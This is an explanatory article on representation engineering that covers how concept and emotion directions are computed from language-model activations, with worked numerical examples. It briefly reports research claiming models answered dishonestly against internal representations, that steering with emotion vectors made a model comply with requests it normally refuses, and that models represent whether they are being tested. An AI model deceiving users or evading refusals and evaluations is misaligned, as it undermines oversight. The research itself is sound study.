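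Prompting the model to be more truthful did not raise the score. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models had been dishonest, in the sense of giving answers they internally represented as false. That may be too strong, because the 13B model scored 50.3% when asked to rate the truthfulness of each answer in words, about as well as LAT did (49.6% to 54.2%, depending on the stimuli). Much of the gap could therefore come from how the question is asked.

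### Four tests for a direction

Zou and colleagues sort the evidence for a direction into four kinds of experiment:

- Correlation: does the direction predict the concept in new texts, including texts unlike those used to find it?
- Manipulation: does strengthening or suppressing it change the model's behavior, compared with a baseline?
- Termination: does performance drop when it is removed? If so, the model needed it.
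- Recovery: if one removes the concept completely and puts back only this direction, does performance return? If so, the direction is sufficient.

Correlation supports the claim that a model forms a representation of a concept, while the other three methods help test whether the model uses it. A correlation can also reflect something related to the concept rather than the concept itself. For example, Zou and colleagues' immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" even in benign outputs, probably because the phrase often accompanies immoral acts.

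Their experiment on memorized quotations includes a good baseline for manipulation. LLaMA-2-13B completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a direction for memorized text, found using the opening lines of well-known books, cut this to 37.9%. The baseline, a vector with the same entries in shuffled order, left it at 87.4%. With the memorized-text direction subtracted, the model could still date historical events almost as well as before (96.2%, down from 97.2%), so the subtraction had not just damaged its memory in general.

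### The best classifier barely steered

Zou and colleagues used three of the tests to compare ways of computing a direction for utility, roughly how good a situation is, in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They took pairs of scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. In each pair, one scenario has higher utility than the other. Since the prompt template was about happiness, the resulting directions are probably close to valence.

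"Representation Engineering" compared five directions for utility: the first principal component of the activations, the difference between two clusters found without labels, the difference between the average high-utility and low-utility activations, the weights of a logistic regression (a standard linear probe), and the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate".

For correlation, they measured how well each direction classified new scenarios. For manipulation, they cut off 250 scenarios midway and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A sentiment classifier then judged whether the continuation with the direction added was more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out and measured the drop in accuracy.

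Logistic regression classified best, but adding or subtracting its weights had little or no effect on the model's behavior. "Love" minus "Hate" did well at classification and steering, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The principal component and the clusters had a substantial effect in all three tests. The mean difference did best overall.

One might expect the logistic regression result, because a probe can separate two groups using small, consistent differences that later layers don't use, whereas adding the difference between the groups' means moves an activation from one group towards the other. The "Love" minus "Hate" result is harder to interpret. The model may not depend on that direction, or it may represent the same information along several others, so removing one would do little harm.

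The comparison covers only one concept in one model and doesn't include a recovery test. The sentiment classifier would also give a higher score to any vector that made the text more cheerful, whether or not the events in it got better. Still, the comparison is good evidence that classification accuracy alone is a poor way to choose a steering direction.

### Six emotions in LLaMA-2

Zou and colleagues also applied LAT to happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They used GPT-4 to help collect more than 1,200 short scenarios, each meant to evoke one of these emotions without naming it. They then plotted the activations with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while keeping neighbors together as far as possible. The emotions were mixed together in early layers and gradually separated into six clusters in later ones. Scenarios that evoke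 two emotions at once, such as clearing out one's workspace for retirement (happiness and sadness), formed separate clusters.

The clusters suggest that the model distinguishes the six emotions, or at least the kinds of events that go with them. A t-SNE map can't show which, and it can make clusters look more distinct than they are. It also doesn't show whether each emotion has a direction. Zou and colleagues computed a reading vector for each emotion to test this. They describe these vectors as highly effective at classifying scenarios but give no accuracy figures, although they do for utility (81.0%) and morality (85.0%).

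The researchers then added the vectors to the layers where reading worked best. The tone of the model's replies changed from its usual measured style to gushing excitement or desperate apology. An induced mood could also change how readily the model complied with requests it would normally refuse.

Zou and colleagues take the shifts in tone to mean that the model tracks its own emotional responses. The experiment doesn't establish this, because adding a vector that represented only the emotional tone of a text, whoever was speaking, would have the same effect. Their more cautious summary is that emotions, "both of others and itself", are salient in the model's representations, and they leave open whether the model has emotions. They didn't run the termination or recovery test on the emotion vectors.

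### Activation addition and its successor

The "Love" minus "Hate" vector came from activation addition, a slightly earlier method that needs only two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). Others had already used vector arithmetic for steering. Researchers had made faces in generated images smile by adding a vector, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for language models, but had to run a separate optimization for each one. Turner and some of the same collaborators had also steered a maze-solving network by adding a vector for the top-right corner.

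Activation addition replaces the optimization with a subtraction. The experimenter pads the two prompts to the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and subtracts the activations at layer *l*. While the model processes a new prompt, the experimenter adds the result to its activations near the start:

h_l ← h_l + c (h_l("Love") − h_l("Hate"))

The coefficient c, typically below 15, sets the strength. With this vector, the model continued a prompt that began "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult.

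Turner and colleagues measured the effect most carefully for the topic of weddings in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the best layer, over 90% of steered completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. They also reduced the toxicity of text from OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, from 0.134 to 0.112 on an automated scale, but the text became less fluent.

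A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) averages the differences over hundreds of varied pairs, so that accidental differences tend to cancel out. It also adds the vector at every token after the prompt rather than at the beginning. This method is simpler than LAT, but it requires labels for the two texts in each pair.

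### What became of the program

Zou and colleagues distinguished their work from activation engineering because they wanted to read concepts as well as steer with them. That distinction has since faded, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats "representation engineering" and "activation engineering" as synonyms. The division into reading and control has lasted better, and *REVEAL* (2026), a paper on the internal states of AI agents, still uses it to introduce the field. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) call LAT foundational but stress that such techniques may be unreliable where concepts are not linear.

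The most detailed account of the results is *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers. It adds a stage between reading and control, in which researchers choose the form of a representation, usually a vector but sometimes a matrix or a curved surface. The contrast with mechanistic interpretability has also softened, as Wehner and colleagues see no clear boundary in practice. They count sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features without being given a concept, as a form of representation engineering.

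Representation engineering controlled models better than prompting or fine-tuning in most of the surveyed comparisons. It beat prompting in 18 and lost in 7, and it beat fine-tuning in 18, tied in 3 and lost in 5. All seven experiments on steering sentiment succeeded. Wehner and colleagues warn that most of these comparisons come from papers proposing a new representation engineering method, and that failures are less likely to be published. AxBench, a broader comparison of several methods, found that prompting was better at steering towards concrete topics.

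LAT's default method, taking a principal component, has held up less well than the rest of representation engineering. Seven papers compared ways of computing a direction from contrasting activations, and the mean difference performed best in six of them. Probe weights usually came next, and principal components tended to do worse.

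## Choosing the texts and tokens that carry an emotion

A mean-difference direction captures whatever differs on average between two sets of texts, including differences the researcher didn't intend. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much this matters for a concept other than emotion, whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, put identical tasks inside them, and computed a direction for each pair of one test framing and one ordinary-use framing, 36 in all.

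Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A direction can therefore be nearly identical across tasks and still depend mostly on the wording of the contrast. Noël did not study emotions, but researchers compute most emotion directions in the same way.

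### Five ways to build a contrast

A template gives the tightest control. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used short movie reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. Only the adjective and verb change, for instance from "incredible" and "enjoyed" to "horrible" and "hated", while the topic and word order stay the same. But the reviews contrast only positive and negative sentiment, so they can't separate fear from anger, and the words that change are themselves sentiment words.

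Zou and colleagues used second-person scenarios in which the prompt template stays the same but the events change with the emotion. Frightening events tend to involve danger and sad events tend to involve loss, so a fear direction derived from these scenarios might represent danger rather than fear.

Text written by real people may express emotions differently from templates and text written by GPT-4. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) used 7,417 comments from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human readers labeled by emotion. The study kept only comments with a single label, from four pleasant emotions (joy, love, excitement and gratitude) and four unpleasant ones (sadness, anger, fear and disgust). The design doesn't control for topic or vocabulary, and many grateful comments presumably contain "thanks".

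Khan and colleagues' fear vector is the average for fear minus the average for the other seven emotions. If pleasant emotions have a valence of +1, unpleasant ones −1 and neutral text 0, the other seven emotions average +1/7, and the fear vector has a valence of −1 − 1/7 = −8/7. This is more negative than the −1 that a contrast between fear and neutral text would give.

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the event constant and changed the emotion of the response. GPT-4o-mini wrote 480 event descriptions without emotion words, covering 20 scenarios in each of eight everyday domains, with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome for each scenario. A small Llama model then responded to every event six times, instructed to express a different emotion each time. Subtracting the average of the six activations from each one removes what the event contributes to all of them.

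Only the effect of the instruction remains, so these directions represent the emotion the model is about to express, which may differ from the one it would recognize in the event. They may also contain information simply carried over from the instruction. A probe could already separate the six emotions perfectly after the first block, probably because attention had copied the requested emotion to the last token.

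Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. The topics include a neighbor who wants to install a fence and a tenant who receives an eviction notice. Every emotion gets every topic equally often, so the averages should not favor any topic. Claude had to convey the emotion through behavior, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. Within a topic, the events can still differ with the emotion. For example, a relieved tenant has probably learned that the notice was a mistake.

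Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, generated a new set of stories with the same prompt and checked 300 of them by hand. The intended emotion was clear in 298, and none of the stories named it. In one of the two failures, a character who should have been perplexed came across as guilty.

| Design | Same for every emotion | Changes with the emotion | Tokens |
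| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templated reviews | Topic, word order | Adjective and verb | The adjective |
| Second-person scenarios | Prompt template | Events | End of the template |
| Labeled comments | Type of text | Topic, writer, vocabulary | Average of all tokens |
| One event, six emotions | Event description | Instruction | Last token of the prompt |
| Stories on shared topics | Mix of topics, writer | Plot details, behavior | Average from the 50th token |

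### The word, the last token or an average

Tigges and colleagues used activations at the emotional word, which give a strong signal but tie the direction to individual words. A story that never names its emotion may not have such a word. Tigges and colleagues also found that models store sentiment at commas, periods and names. When they removed the sentiment direction only at the commas in movie reviews, the model lost 36% of its above-chance accuracy.

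The activation at the last token can reflect the whole text. This position is most useful when every text ends with the same token, such as the end of a prompt template, because that token's own embedding then cancels when the activations are subtracted. In a conversation, the choice of final token can determine whose emotion the researcher measures. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the punctuation at the end of the user's message with the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. Projections during the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those at the colon and 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. If the user is frightened, the activations at the colon may already reflect the calm reply that follows.

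An average over many tokens depends less on any single token, but includes tokens that have little to do with the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues skipped the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion might not be apparent yet. This rule would discard most short comments entirely, so Khan and colleagues averaged over the whole comment.

Such choices can outweigh the differences between models. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, applied one procedure to several families of small models, taking activations from the last token of short descriptive passages. In five of the six families, the pattern of similarities among 21 emotions was much the same, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. In a second procedure, where the model writes the emotional text itself, changing eight settings reduced the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.03 within the same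 model. The settings included the token, the layer, the number of prompts and the chat format, so the choice of token accounts for only part of the drop.

### Choosing a layer without flattering the result

Early layers mostly represent the emotional content of individual words, while later ones combine it with context. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two versions of a message, one saying that a couple's relationship had been going well and the other that it had been going badly. Both continued with the same sentence about the couple's anniversary party. During that sentence, projections onto the happiness direction barely differed between the versions in early layers but remained clearly different in late ones.

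Most of their analyses used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, but that depth isn't best for every model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on two open models. Gemma-4-E4B's emotion vectors matched human valence ratings best at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on the stories used. Apertus-8B's vectors barely matched the ratings until halfway through the model, and matched them best at layer 23 or 31 of 32.

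When a researcher tries every layer and reports the best score, that score tends to be too high because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose a fear direction has a true accuracy of 70% at each of 30 layers, and the researcher tests each layer on the same 100 texts. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 30 scores would on average be about two standard errors too high, or roughly 79%. Neighboring layers tend to make similar errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The researcher should therefore choose the layer on one set of texts and measure the reported score on another.

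When Tigges and colleagues compared methods, they reported each method's best result across layers. This probably inflated their figures only slightly, because a random direction still scored below 1% at its best layer.

Khan and colleagues separated the two steps. They scored each layer on GoEmotions comments that they had not used to compute the directions, and on a second dataset of conversations, EmpatheticDialogues:

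S = 0.7 · min(A_GO, A_ED) + 0.3 · min(Q_GO, Q_ED)

GO and ED are the two datasets. A is the average AUROC for seven emotions, where AUROC is the probability that a random text with the emotion has a higher projection than a random text without it. Q is the 25th percentile of the seven AUROCs. Taking the lower of the two datasets' values penalizes layers that work on only one dataset, and Q penalizes layers that fail for some emotions. Khan and colleagues also averaged each AUROC over three adjacent layers. They used this method to choose layer 14 in one model and layer 18 in another, then kept those layers for all their sentiment tests.

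Hollowell instead chose layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B's 46 layers in advance, to match the two-thirds rule. In a later sweep, the similarities among the emotions were almost identical from layer 27 to layer 34, so the exact choice mattered little in that model.

New texts from the same source are a weak test of an emotion direction. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. On held-out dialogues, it picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of scenario (chance is 7%). But the natural documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. GPT-4o-mini wrote the test set that Wang and colleagues call out-of-domain, using the same procedure as for the original set, so it tests new events more than new kinds of text.

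### Confounds and how to notice them

The words that a direction makes more likely can reveal a topic confound. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes three features of a Llama model that responded most strongly to boredom, excitement and confusion. The boredom feature promoted words such as "waiting" and "patience", the excitement feature "festival" and "camping", and the confusion feature "street" and "sidewalk". They looked like emotion features only because people are often bored while waiting and excited at festivals.

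Vocabulary remains a confound even when the stories contain no emotion words, because sad stories still mention tears. Hollowell tested this by averaging the context-free embeddings of each story's tokens, without using Gemma's layers. These averages alone reproduced much of the pattern of similarities at layer 31 and part of the match with human valence ratings, but very little of the match with arousal ratings. A plausible map of emotions is therefore weak evidence that the model has understood the stories.

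If the two sets of texts differ in style, a direction unrelated to the concept can still separate them. In the dataset Noël examined, the examples of testing were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the other examples were requests from real users. Directions with no information about testing recovered a substantial part of the published scores. Comparing Claude's sad stories with neutral encyclopedia articles would create the same problem.

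Stereotyped stories can produce a direction that misses quieter forms of an emotion. Hollowell applied Gemma's emotion vectors to 47,274 documents and took the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors. The 320 results included only 72 distinct passages. According to Hollowell, the vectors worked like a single detector for racing hearts. The prompt's request for bodily sensations may partly explain this. Sofroniew and colleagues removed directions common in neutral text from their vectors, but they expect some confounds to remain.

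Using one model as both writer and judge can hide such problems. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to write their events and to judge whether the responses expressed the right emotion, although they checked its judgments by hand. If a model associates fear only with obvious threats, its texts and judgments will share that limitation, so their agreement won't reveal it. A single judge can also confuse near-synonyms, such as dread and horror. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* addressed this with a panel of five models, at least three of which had to agree.

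Van der Ben and colleagues had Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write a set of stories, then computed emotion vectors for both models from both sets. Valence was clear in all four combinations. In both models, the match with human arousal ratings was better with Gemma's stories, reaching 0.45, than with Apertus's, where it was at most 0.21. The difference must therefore come from the stories, because if each model handled its own writing better, Apertus would have done better with its own stories.

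### From stories to faces

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, which allows a more demanding comparison of sources. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected material for six emotions from seven sources: stories from three models, two sets of photographs of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), synthetic portraits and synthetic scenes. They computed separate emotion vectors from each source in three vision-language models.

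Within a model, the story and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of 0.15 to 0.31. This is well above the near-zero similarity of random directions, but at 0.25, projecting one vector onto the other keeps only about 6% of its squared length (0.25²).

The relations among the emotions transferred better. Xing and colleagues found the rotation that best matched five story vectors to their image counterparts, then applied it to the sixth. With AffectNet and the synthetic images, the rotated vector had a similarity of 0.29 to 0.53 with the correct image vector, and all 27 comparisons exceeded a threshold based on shuffled labels. Story vectors were also about as effective as image vectors at changing how the models interpreted faces.

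One explanation is that much of each vector is specific to its source and has little effect on the model's answers. In one model, Xing and colleagues separated the part of each vector that was shared across sources and models from the rest. The shared part steered slightly better than the whole vector, and the rest had almost no effect.

The relations among emotions depended more on the source of the texts or images than on the choice of model. Median agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 between different models with the same source, but 0.66 for the same model with different sources. RAF-DB, a photo collection, was the main outlier. Its vectors put disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, while the other sources more often put disgust near anger and fear near surprise. A researcher who used only RAF-DB might have attributed these placements to the models rather than to the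 photos.

### Repairing a fear contrast

Suppose a researcher writes frightening stories about people alone in forests at night and calm stories about people having breakfast in sunny kitchens. The two sets differ in darkness as well as fear. For simplicity, let an activation have two coordinates, the first for fear and the second for darkness. If the frightening stories average (3, 4) and the calm ones average (0, 0), the mean-difference direction is (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8).

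A text about a peaceful night under the stars, with the activation (0, 4), has a projection of 3.2 onto the supposed fear direction, while a text about a terrified patient in a bright dentist's office, at (3, 0), has a projection of only 1.8.

To repair the contrast, the researcher writes every situation in several emotional versions and includes both dark and bright settings:

| Situation | Afraid | Calm | Angry |
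| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A branch snaps outside a tent at night | Nadia held her breath and groped for the flashlight. | Nadia guessed it was a deer and went on reading. | Nadia knew it was her brother's prank and yelled at him to stop. |
| A dentist switches on the lamp | Omar gripped the chair and asked if they could wait. | Omar leaned back and thought about lunch. | Omar snapped that he had been waiting for an hour. |

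If half the situations are dark, the afraid versions average (3, 2) and the calm ones (0, 2). Their difference is (3, 0), which points along fear alone. The camper's projection falls to 0 and the patient's rises to 3.

Fear and calm differ in valence and arousal, so subtracting the average activation for calm versions of the stories from the average for frightened versions leaves both differences in the direction. Subtracting the average for angry versions instead removes much of both, since anger is also unpleasant and activated, and leaves more of what is specific to fear. The researcher should also keep all versions of a situation in the same set when dividing the stories between computing the direction, choosing the layer and testing. Otherwise a direction could score well by recognizing a story detail, such as the tent in Nadia's story. The final test should include texts by other writers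 about frightened people, some of whom never hold their breath or grip a chair.

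## Computing an emotion direction from differences of means

Once a researcher has balanced texts and has chosen a token and a layer, the calculation is a single subtraction. Let μ₊ be the average activation over the frightened texts and μ₋ the average over the calm ones. The vector for fear is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

and dividing v by its length gives the mean-difference direction. There is nothing to train, which is part of the method's appeal. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to look for unwanted behaviors in models.

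Adding v to the average calm activation gives the average frightened activation, so the length of v is a natural unit for steering strength.

### One vector for each emotion

With many emotions, the researcher needs something to subtract from each average. The two usual choices are neutral text and the average of all the emotions:

v_e = μ_e − μ_neutral

v_e = μ_e − μ̄, where μ̄ = (μ_1 + … + μ_K) / K

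Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, computed a vector for each of 27 emotions. They took the mean last-token activation over GoEmotions comments labeled with only that emotion and subtracted the mean for neutral text. Sofroniew and colleagues instead subtracted the mean across all 171 emotions in their study.

Subtracting the neutral mean instead of the mean across emotions adds the same vector, μ̄ − μ_neutral, to every emotion vector. This shared vector contains whatever distinguishes emotional texts in general from neutral ones, including any difference in style. Adding it can change whether two emotions appear similar or opposite. Suppose joy averages (1, 3), fear averages (−1, 3) and neutral text averages (0, 0), where the first coordinate is valence and the second is how emotional the text is. With the neutral mean subtracted, the vectors for joy and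 fear have a cosine similarity of 0.8. With the mean of the two emotions subtracted, they become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a cosine similarity of −1.

If researchers subtract the average of all the emotions' means from each emotion's mean, the vectors for two emotions are always exact opposites. With more emotions the effect is weaker, but the vectors still sum to zero. A claim that the joy and fear vectors are similar therefore means little unless the researchers also report what they subtracted.

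Subtracting the average also makes every vector depend on the list of emotions. Adding ten more words for anger would pull μ̄ towards anger and shift all the other vectors away from it. Subtracting neutral text avoids this, but the neutral texts then have to match the emotional ones in topic and style. A researcher who starts with neutral text can still switch to the average later, because subtracting the mean of the emotion vectors from each of them cancels μ_neutral. Sun and colleagues do this before looking for valence and arousal, so their neutral comments don't affect the axes they find.

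### Why the unrelated variation cancels

The case for averaging rests on a simple model of an activation:

h(x) = b + s(x) c + r(x)

Here b is a base that all the texts share, c is the concept vector, and s(x) is 1 for frightened texts and 0 for calm ones. Everything else about the text, such as its topic, its wording and its characters, goes into r(x). Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

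μ₊ − μ₋ = (b + c + r̄₊) − (b + r̄₋) = c + (r̄₊ − r̄₋)

where r̄₊ and r̄₋ are the averages of r(x) in the two groups. The base cancels whatever it is. The rest cancels only if it is the same on average in both groups. Collecting more texts does not help with a systematic difference, such as frightening stories that all take place at night.

Chance differences shrink with more texts, but the errors add up across an activation's many coordinates. Suppose c has a length of 10, and r(x) has 4,096 independent entries with a variance of 1, which gives it a typical length of 64. With n texts in each group, the error in the estimate of c has a typical length of √(2 × 4,096 / n). For 100 texts per group, this is about 9, almost as long as c, so the estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.74 with the true one. Two researchers who each collected 100 different texts per group would get directions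 with a cosine of about 0.55 and might conclude that they had found different concepts. With 1,200 texts per group, the number of stories Sofroniew and colleagues had for each emotion, the error falls to 2.6 and the cosine with the true direction rises to 0.97. These figures are only a rough guide, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

Pairing the texts makes part of the cancellation exact. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* points out that subtracting within a pair removes whatever the two texts share. The formula stays the same, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing helps because it makes each event contribute equally to both groups.

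The same is true of Wang and colleagues' six-emotion design. They subtract each event's average, average the results for each emotion, subtract the overall mean and scale to length 1. If every event has all six responses, this gives the same directions as subtracting μ̄ from each μ_e, and their second subtraction step changes nothing.

The model of the activation assumes that fear adds the same vector c to every text, which may be wrong. If fear of a dog adds (2, 1) and fear of an exam adds (2, −1), the difference of means for a balanced set of stories is (2, 0). This is a reasonable summary of what the two fears have in common, although fear doesn't shift the activation of any text in the set by exactly that amount.

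### Projecting out a topic

When the groups are not balanced, the researcher can try to repair the vector afterwards. Suppose that the sad texts average (3, 2) and the calm ones average (1, 0), so the difference is (2, 2). If the second axis represents topic, the researcher can remove the part of the difference along the topic direction p = (0, 1):

v′ = v − (v·p) p = (2, 2) − 2 (0, 1) = (2, 0)

This works perfectly here because sadness and topic are perpendicular. If the topic direction were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the same operation would turn a true sadness vector of (2, 0) into (1.28, −0.96). The result has no topic component, but it has lost 36% of its squared length and has a cosine of 0.8 with the original. Balancing the texts is therefore better than correcting the vector later, which also requires knowing the topic direction.

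Sofroniew and colleagues used a version of this correction that doesn't require naming the confounds. They noticed that properties unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the projections onto their vectors. They ran Claude on emotionally neutral transcripts, computed the principal components of its activations, and took as many of the top components as were needed to explain 50% of the variance. They then projected all of these components out of each emotion vector:

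v_e′ = v_e − (v_e·p_1) p_1 − … − (v_e·p_m) p_m

A model's activations vary a great deal even on text without emotion, so the directions of greatest variation there probably represent something else. If an emotion direction overlaps even slightly with one of them, this unrelated variation can obscure the emotion. Suppose an emotion direction is (0.99, 0.14), and activations on neutral text vary along the second coordinate with a standard deviation of 10. The projection onto the emotion direction then fluctuates from token to token with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If a sad passage raises the first coordinate by 2, the fluctuations will often hide the increase.

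The correction reduced the fluctuations between tokens. The main findings were qualitatively the same with the uncorrected vectors, so they don't depend on the arbitrary 50% threshold. But the method can only remove confounds that vary in neutral text. It probably wouldn't remove the association with racing hearts that Hollowell found in Gemma's fear vectors, because neutral transcripts seldom mention racing hearts.

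### The best classifier points elsewhere

Suppose now that the texts are balanced and the sad ones differ from the calm ones by exactly δ = (2, 0). Within each group, activations still vary, with covariance

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The second coordinate might represent how formal the writing is. Its average is the same in both groups, but formal texts tend to score higher on the first coordinate.

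A linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups, takes this variation into account. Its direction is

w = Σ⁻¹ δ = (1/0.36) [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] (2, 0) = (5.56, −4.44)

which points along (1, −0.8). The cosine with δ is 1/√1.64, or 0.78, an angle of 39 degrees.

The discriminant uses the second coordinate although it says nothing about sadness by itself. If a text scores 1 on formality, its score on the first coordinate is probably about 0.8 too high, so the discriminant subtracts 0.8 times the formality. What remains is a cleaner measure of sadness. Principal component analysis does the reverse. It looks for the direction of greatest total variation, which tilts towards the correlated noise. If both groups are the same size and follow normal distributions, the three methods compare as follows:

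| Method | Direction | Cosine with δ | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 84% |
| Linear discriminant | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | 95% |
| First principal component | (1, 0.55) | 0.87 | 75% |

The discriminant direction, (1, −0.8), is the best classifier, but sadness moves activations along (1, 0). Steering along the discriminant would make the text less formal as well as sadder.

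The discriminant's advantage also depends on the correlation staying the same. If formality and the first coordinate had a correlation of −0.8 in a new collection of texts, the discriminant's accuracy would drop to 72%, while the mean difference would still get 84%. The discriminant is also harder to use with 4,096-dimensional activations, because Σ then has more than 8 million distinct entries. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, Σ has no inverse unless the researcher modifies it.

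Logistic regression, the most common probe, behaves much like the discriminant. It adjusts its weights to predict the labels of all the training texts, so it can separate groups better than the line between their averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove that with unlimited data from two normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression finds exactly the direction Σ⁻¹δ. When a flat boundary can separate the training texts perfectly, logistic regression approaches the direction with the widest margin between the groups. In both cases, the direction can tilt away from the concept to avoid interference from another feature.

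### Mass-mean probes and the direction of truth

Marks and Tegmark studied how LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." They proposed using the mean difference δ as a probe and called this mass-mean probing. For new kinds of statements, the probe projects an activation h onto δ and applies the logistic function to the result. For statements from the same source as the training data, it uses the linear discriminant δᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. In both cases, δ is their estimate of what truth adds to an activation, and they apply the Σ⁻¹ correction only where they can expect the same noise as in the training data.

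They then tested whether their directions changed the model's answers. They gave the model statements like "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", each followed by "This statement is:" for the model to complete. Using the direction computed from statements about cities, they added it to the model's activations at the end of each false statement, or subtracted it at the end of each true one. A score of 0 means the difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" did not change. A score of 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally does true ones, or labeled true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it normally does false ones.

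| Training statements | Direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

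The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy, so accuracy would not have predicted the large gap in the 13B model. Across all the paper's truth datasets, the mean difference had the larger effect in seven out of eight comparisons. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments, reproduced the mean-difference result for statements about cities and their negations, with scores of 0.88 and 0.98.

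The toy example suggests one reason for the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gave the same probe output as the average activation for true ones. In the example, the scaled discriminant is (1.22, −0.98), while the mean difference is (2, 0). If later layers use only the first coordinate, adding the discriminant has 61% of the effect of adding the mean difference, although both change the probe's output by the same amount.

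A large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents the concept it is named after. Marks and Tegmark also computed a mean difference between texts ending in likely and unlikely words, regardless of whether the texts were true. In the 13B model, this vector still scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, which may explain part of the result, but they list the result as an open question.

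### A guarantee for the worst case

In a post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose gives a theoretical reason why the mean difference works. The argument allows for labels that are slightly wrong. For example, people might label texts as sad while the model tracks something related, such as loss. Suppose the model computes its concept from an activation h with a linear function β·h + α. The researcher doesn't know β and assumes only that this function predicts the labels better than a constant guess would.

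Belrose first proves that β must then have a positive dot product with δ. If it did not, the function's average output would be no higher for sad texts than for calm ones. With any of the usual convex loss functions, such a predictor can do no better than a constant, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, any β with a positive dot product can satisfy the assumption after rescaling.

The researcher wants to add a vector that raises β·h for every β that remains possible. Only δ and its positive multiples guarantee this. In the example with δ = (2, 0), the model's β could be (1, k) for any number k. Adding (1, 0) raises β·h by 1 whatever k is. Adding a unit vector along the discriminant, (0.78, −0.62), changes β·h by 0.78 − 0.62k. If k is 2, this change is negative, so adding the vector weakens the model's concept.

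The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size. It assumes that the model reads the concept linearly at that layer and that the researcher knows the true averages. It also doesn't protect against confounds. If δ is (2, 2) because the sad texts differ in topic, a model that reads only the topic still satisfies the assumption, and adding δ is guaranteed to change the topic. The worst case may be rare in trained models, but a researcher who knows little about how later layers read an activation has good reason not to assume a particular k.

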